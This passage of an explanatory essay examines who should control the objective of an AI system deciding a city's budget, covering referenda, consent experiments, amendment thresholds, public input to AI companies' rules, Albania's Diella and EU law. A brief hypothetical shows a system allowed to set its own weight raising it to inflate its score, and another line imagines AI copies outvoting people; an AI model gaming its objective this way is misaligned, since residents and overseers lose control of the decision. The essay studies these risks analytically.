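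Perhaps the city could solve the problem by holding a referendum. If 70,000 residents vote to let the system decide alone, they give it a mandate that the engineers could not.

The 30,000 people who voted against the system in the referendum still haven't consented to it. The referendum binds them only if majority decisions already have authority, in which case the system's authority also comes from majority rule. Permanent delegation is therefore hard to justify, because a majority that forbids all later votes on the system relies on the authority of majorities while denying that authority to later ones.

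The mandate also weakens as the population changes. Suppose that 5% of the city's adults die or move away each year, and newcomers and young people reaching voting age take their places. The share of the electorate that had no chance to vote on the system will be about 19% after four years, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. This supports a term closer to a council's than to a lifetime, though it doesn't set an exact limit.

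Estlund's idea of *normative consent* does not seem to remove the need for repeated votes. He argues that if it would be morally wrong to refuse consent to an authority, people are bound as if they had consented. A supporter could say that refusing a system that saves lives would be wrong. But Estlund applies the idea only to arrangements whose value can be recognised from every qualified point of view, and the east-sider can reasonably doubt the system's objective.

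The vote would also have to leave the city able to reverse its decision. The Roman republic appointed dictators for particular emergencies, traditionally for no more than six months. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life, so his term would not legally expire until he died.

### What people would accept

People can accept a government that has no right to rule or reject one that does. Surveys and experiments measure acceptance. Acceptance matters because a city can't easily run a system that residents refuse to obey, but accuracy doesn't guarantee even that. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people regard power as rightful when the rules come from sources they think represent them, and that good performance alone isn't enough.

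In early 2021, researchers at IE University asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. A slim majority of the Europeans liked the idea, but they didn't endorse a system that decides alone, since the AI would still share parliament with human members. They may also have been expressing a low opinion of their politicians.

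A newer experiment tested *losers' consent*, the willingness of people who lose a decision to accept it as fair. For *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 181 Americans online to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for hiring domestic workers. However they voted, the website showed them that the decision had gone the other way.

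The researchers randomly varied whether participants first gave an AI system a voice interview of about 45 minutes on their lives and opinions, and whether they saw a chart of other interviewees. The chart arranged these interviewees by how strongly a language model predicted that they would support the proposal, and participants could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. The predictions matched people's stated positions 82% of the time on average.

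Among participants who hadn't given an interview, the chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, though that result was less certain. The chart seems to have made losing more acceptable to them, even though their opinions on the proposals didn't measurably change.

The interview made people feel more heard, but it also weakened the chart's effect. The published estimates imply that the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and were more resentful when they lost. If so, a city that asked residents for a lot of input before its system decided might disappoint them more than one that asked for less. The study was small, though, and nobody had to live with the decisions.

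The experiment also shows why acceptance can't establish a right to decide. The interview recordings were genuine, but no vote had produced the announced result. To make the losses believable, the researchers selected which interviewees appeared on the chart so that the average prediction matched that result. One participant suspected the vote percentages "were not real", but hearing a recording of their own interview reassured them.

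## Who may change the objective

Suppose the invented city's residents have let the system decide alone for four years, with every score at a weight of 1. The hospital nearest the east side closed in the second year, and many people now think that *w*, the weight on an east-side score, should be 3. Whoever can make or refuse that change has final control over the budget, whatever the software calculates.

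### Five kinds of change

Changing the objective can mean any of five things.

1. **Retuning a weight.** The city raises *w* from 1 to 3, and the clinic wins.
2. **Replacing an indicator.** The city stops adding up residents' scores and adds up years of life instead. Totals from before and after the change are then in different units, so nobody can compare them to see whether the change helped.
3. **Adding a constraint.** The city requires that every resident live within half an hour of a doctor, which excludes the buses.
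4. **Changing who counts.** The city adds commuters and 16-year-olds, or drops people who arrived in the past year.
5. **Switching the system off.** The council goes back to holding hearings. If it has made no other arrangement, nothing gets funded.

Changing who counts also affects every later change, because people who aren't counted usually have no vote on whether to include them. In 1959, Swiss men voted about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they voted about two to one in favour. The men of the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept women out of cantonal votes until the Federal Supreme Court overruled them in 1990.

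A single reform can combine several kinds of change. The 2026 reform of the American lung score adjusted a weight and replaced the formula that turns distance into points.

### Seven possible holders

| Holder | What it knows | To whom it answers | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | How the software behaves, including faults that nobody else has noticed | The client or employer who pays it | Passing off a change of policy as a bug fix |
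| Expert board | The likely effects of each option in its field | Whoever appoints its members | Presenting its profession's priorities as technical facts |
| Legislature | What voters complain about, and what else needs money | Voters, at the next election | Raising its supporters' weights before the election |
| Court | The law, and the facts of the cases people bring | Higher courts, and lawmakers who can amend the law | Reading its own policy into a vaguely worded right |
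| Citizens' assembly | The evidence and arguments it heard | Almost nobody once it disbands | Letting the organisers steer it through their choice of speakers |
| Measured population | Its own wants and circumstances | Only itself | Cutting a minority's weight, or no longer counting it |
| The system itself | The data people have given it | Nobody, unless someone can switch it off | Adopting an objective on which high scores are easy |

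The operator often has this power though nobody decided to grant it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that automating a decision usually requires outside specialists, who then make policy choices without authorisation. One of their examples is COMPAS, software that estimates the risk posed by people awaiting trial. It gave a company, Northpointe, influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state. An engineer who decides whether to rescale the city's scores is in a similar position.

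The operator may be the only person available to intervene when the system malfunctions, for example by paying the same invoice every ten seconds. The city could therefore let the operator stop the system at any time, but not restart it with a different objective.

To illustrate the last row of the table, suppose the system may set *w* itself and its task is to maximize the total score. The best total is 270,000, from the buses, when *w* is 1, but the clinic scores 990,000 when *w* is 10. The system would therefore set *w* as high as it could, and the east side would get its clinic because a larger *w* produces a higher score, not because of broken promises.

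The longer a system runs, the harder it becomes to switch off. Stone and Mittelstadt describe "embeddedness", people's tendency to stop re-examining an institution's legitimacy once it is part of daily life. After ten years without a budget hearing, the city may also have no councillor who has ever run one. It could preserve the skill by having councillors decide one part of the budget themselves every year.

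### The regress

The residents could choose *w* themselves. Suppose the city asks every adult to name a weight, and 60,000 west-siders say 1, 30,000 west-siders say 3, and all 10,000 east-siders say 10. The median answer is 1, so the buses win. The average is 2.5, which is above the tipping point of 2, so the clinic wins. Somebody has to choose between the median and the average before the city can use the poll. The city could hold a vote on that too, but it would need to decide how to count the votes and whether commuters could take part.

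Baum sees a circularity in taking an aggregation rule from the public's aggregate values, so adding more votes doesn't help. The same problem affects the choice of whose values count (standing) and how to measure them. He notes that Prasad calls this the "democratic imposition problem", since designers have to impose some of their own values to set up a procedure meant to follow everyone's.

A rule that would choose itself might stop the regress. The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), call a voting rule *self-stable* if no rival rule could get enough votes under it to replace it. Self-stability is useful, but it doesn't make a rule fair. A rule that required unanimity for any change would survive as long as one person benefited from it.

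Democracies face the same regress. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required all thirteen states to approve any amendment. In 1787 the drafters of the present constitution wrote that nine states would be enough to bring it into force. That broke the existing rules, so any good reason Americans now have to accept the constitution must come from something else, probably mostly from what later generations have been able to do under it, including amending it.

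The regress refutes the claim that a system based on measured preferences takes moral choices out of human hands, because some person or group chose the counting rule by other means. It doesn't make such a system worse than a parliament. Baum gives a further reason to ask who chose the rule: several counting rules are ethically defensible, so a designer can work out which one will produce the result she wants and then justify it on ethical grounds.

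### When a majority can't change the objective

Suppose the city's charter says that changing *w* needs 60% of the vote. In a referendum, 55,000 residents vote to raise *w* from 1 to 3 and 45,000 vote against. The change fails and the city buys buses, as the smaller group wanted. If the original weight passed with 51,000 votes, before the charter set the 60% threshold, a smaller majority now binds a larger one, which is called *entrenchment*.

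There are reasons to make the objective somewhat hard to change. If opinion hovers around 50% and a bare majority is enough, *w* could change every year, leaving the city with a half-built clinic. A high threshold can also protect minorities, but a 60% threshold protects only those of at least 40%. The east side has 10% of the adults, so everyone else could easily repeal the half-hour constraint if they wanted to. A threshold above 90% would let the east side block the repeal, but it would also let any other group of 10,000 residents veto any change to the objective. Requiring a majority in each district would protect the east side more precisely.

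Constitutions differ widely on this.

| Country | What an amendment usually requires |
|---|---|
| United States | Two thirds of both houses of Congress, then three quarters of the states, so 13 states can block it |
| Germany | Two thirds of both chambers, with some principles, such as human dignity, beyond amendment |
| Ireland | Approval by parliament, then a simple majority in a referendum |

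Ireland's 2018 vote on abortion could undo its 1983 vote because the threshold for changing its constitution is low. Higher thresholds are easier to defend for constitutions that mostly fix procedures and rights, because ordinary majorities still decide the budget. A weight like *w* determines the budget itself, so making it hard to change is closer to writing one year's spending into the constitution. A high threshold is easier to justify for the rules on whose preferences count, since a temporary majority could otherwise change those rules to make itself permanent.

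A *sunset clause* makes a rule expire unless somebody renews it. Britain's parliament has to pass a new act every five years to keep the law governing the armed forces. Suppose the city's objective expires after four years unless 60% vote to renew it. The 45,000 can no longer keep *w* at 1, but the 55,000 still can't set it to 3. What happens next depends on the charter. If the council takes over, residents get their hearings back. If the old objective continues until voters agree on a new one, the sunset clause has no effect.

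### Changes that nobody votes on

An objective can also change without any formal decision. Suppose the city lets the software re-estimate *w* every month from residents' latest answers, moving it a tenth of the way towards the new estimate. It starts at 1, and every month the estimate is 3. After *n* months,

*w* = 3 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ

This gives 1.94 after six months and 2.04 after seven, so the system switches from the buses to the clinic in the seventh month. The largest single step, in the first month, is 0.2. A charter that required a vote on any step larger than 0.25 would therefore never trigger one. If the charter instead limited the total change since the last vote to 0.25, residents would vote by the second month.

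The other way to change the objective is to change whose values the system samples. Suppose *w* stays at 1 and nobody changes their mind, but west-siders get bored with the app and stop answering. If *W* west-siders still take part, the clinic scores 90,000 + *W* and the buses score 3*W*, so the clinic wins once *W* falls below 45,000. Losing half the west-siders has the same effect on the result as doubling *w*, which would have needed a referendum. An app update that ran only on newer phones could just as easily exclude the poorer half of the east side.

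Baum surveys ways people could deliberately change the objective. Designers could give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions or group people's votes as gerrymandering does. Once a system is running, outsiders could intimidate rivals, tell them the wrong day to vote, forcibly assimilate them or kill them. If AI systems ever had standing, somebody could copy the software until the copies outvoted everyone else.

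Some of the distortion is already in the data. Baum points out that even a system counting everyone alive today would give the values of Indigenous peoples in the Americas less influence than they would have had without genocide.

He doesn't think every change to aggregate values is bad. Women's suffrage changed who had standing, and teaching ethics changes what students value. But the standard for telling good changes from bad ones can't come from the aggregate either.

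The city could at least make such changes visible. With each decision, it could publish the number of people who took part in each district and the result that last year's weights and mix of participants would have produced. If that result differed from the actual one, the council would know to ask why. The comparison wouldn't reveal when the system itself had changed what people want, as when the messages led east-siders to expect longer journeys.

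### Public input to AI companies' rules

Companies that develop AI models write rules for how the models should behave and train them to follow those rules. Two of these companies have asked members of the public what the rules should be.

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project on Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but screened out people unfamiliar with AI. On the online platform Polis, the participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them.

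Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers kept statements that did well in both. Their measure essentially multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants. If 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one support a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, although 78% of all participants support it. A statement with 60% support in each group scores 0.36 and ranks higher. This rule protects the smaller group, which is a reasonable aim, but the researchers, not the participants, chose it.

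The researchers also removed duplicate and irrelevant statements and reworded the rest for training. The resulting "public constitution" overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. They trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and maths, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias. Anthropic didn't adopt the whole public constitution for its products, but in 2024 it added a principle from the project about being accessible to people with disabilities to the rules for Claude 3.

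OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published similar work in August 2025, called *collective alignment*. Over 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible answers to contested questions. Researchers compared these rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules, and found that they mostly agreed. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. It adopted some and declined or postponed others, including proposals to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for adults.

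Both companies kept the final say, and their published rules state this openly. The Model Spec has a chain of command in which neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override the top-level rules. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts and from Claude models, tells Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. If the parties that Claude answers to disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes prevail. The constitution justifies this on the grounds that current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for Claude. It disclaims any special wisdom, so unlike the case for delegation, it doesn't base Anthropic's authority on good judgement. But legal responsibility for a product gives a company a much weaker mandate than a vote would.

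In both projects, the public did not choose the questions or the method of counting, and could not reopen a proposal after the company had rejected it. The projects are better described as consultation than as public control, although they did change some rules, which is more influence than most users of a product can expect.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence. Diella had previously helped people use the government's online services. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), Diella was to take part in awarding public contracts, and in a recorded speech to parliament its avatar promised decisions free of favouritism and corruption.

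Diella's legal basis consists of parts of two presidential decrees appointing Rama and his cabinet. The Albanian Government's list of ministers mentions Diella under Rama's name and makes him responsible for its "establishment and functioning". AKSHI, the national agency for the information society, developed Diella and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella has no staff or budget of its own. Rama therefore has the formal power to change what Diella does, while AKSHI's engineers have the practical power. Microsoft and OpenAI may also have some practical power, since changing an underlying model can alter how a system built on it behaves.

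Prosecutors have accused senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, and the agency's director was placed under house arrest. ABC Color reports no sign so far that anyone used Diella to rig tenders. Still, replacing officials with software offers little protection against bribery if the people who can edit the software can be bribed.

Opponents have twice asked a court to intervene. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella uses, sued because she had agreed to play an online assistant, not a minister. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case continue.

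The other challenge came from 39 opposition members of parliament, who asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It found that the provisions applied to one official and set no general rules, so it couldn't review them in the abstract, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). It also found that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over constitutional powers. Two judges disagreed and would have annulled the provisions, according to the news report *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* notes that the majority did not rule that the appointment was constitutional.

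The court described Diella as a platform that processes data for public tenders and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently. A technological system can't create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official, and the official remains responsible for whatever the system does. Institutions must also be able to suspend such a system for security reasons if somebody may have tampered with its data. None of the principles that Radio Nacional lists settles who decides what makes one bid better than another.

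For now, that question is mostly about the future. In September 2026 the head of Albania's procurement agency said that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports a video message according to which a newer version of Diella handles about 20,000 interactions a day, but these are requests for public services. According to the same message, Diella has been given the task of transforming procurement.

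The specifications may matter more than Diella's title. If they give price 70% of a bid's score and quality 30%, whoever drafted them will have chosen the objective before Diella evaluates any tenders.

### What European Union law covers

Albania is a candidate for EU membership, and two EU laws regulate automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision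 if a lender relies heavily on it, so adding an official who nearly always follows the score may not be enough to avoid the rule.

Article 14 of the AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. This requirement was to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, as the National Law Review reported that month. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as policing and decisions on welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

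Both provisions mainly protect individuals affected by particular decisions. An east-sider could use them if software refused her a disability benefit. They would probably not help her when the city buys buses, because the city has made no decision about her as an individual. Dividing a budget between two services also doesn't appear to be one of the Act's high-risk uses. The app may not even count as AI under the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, such as adding up scores.

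Even for a high-risk system, oversight applies to outputs. The software can correctly apply a wrong objective, and a reviewer who checks only whether it followed its rules will then approve every decision. The overseer can stop the system, but Article 14 gives her no authority to change a weight.

The AI Act comes closest to addressing the objective in its documentation rules. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must state what its developers designed it to optimise and how much the different parameters matter. Regulators can ask to see this document, but the Act gives the public no general right to read it. An east-sider who wanted to know how much weight her preferences carried would have to hope that the city published it or try a freedom-of-information request.
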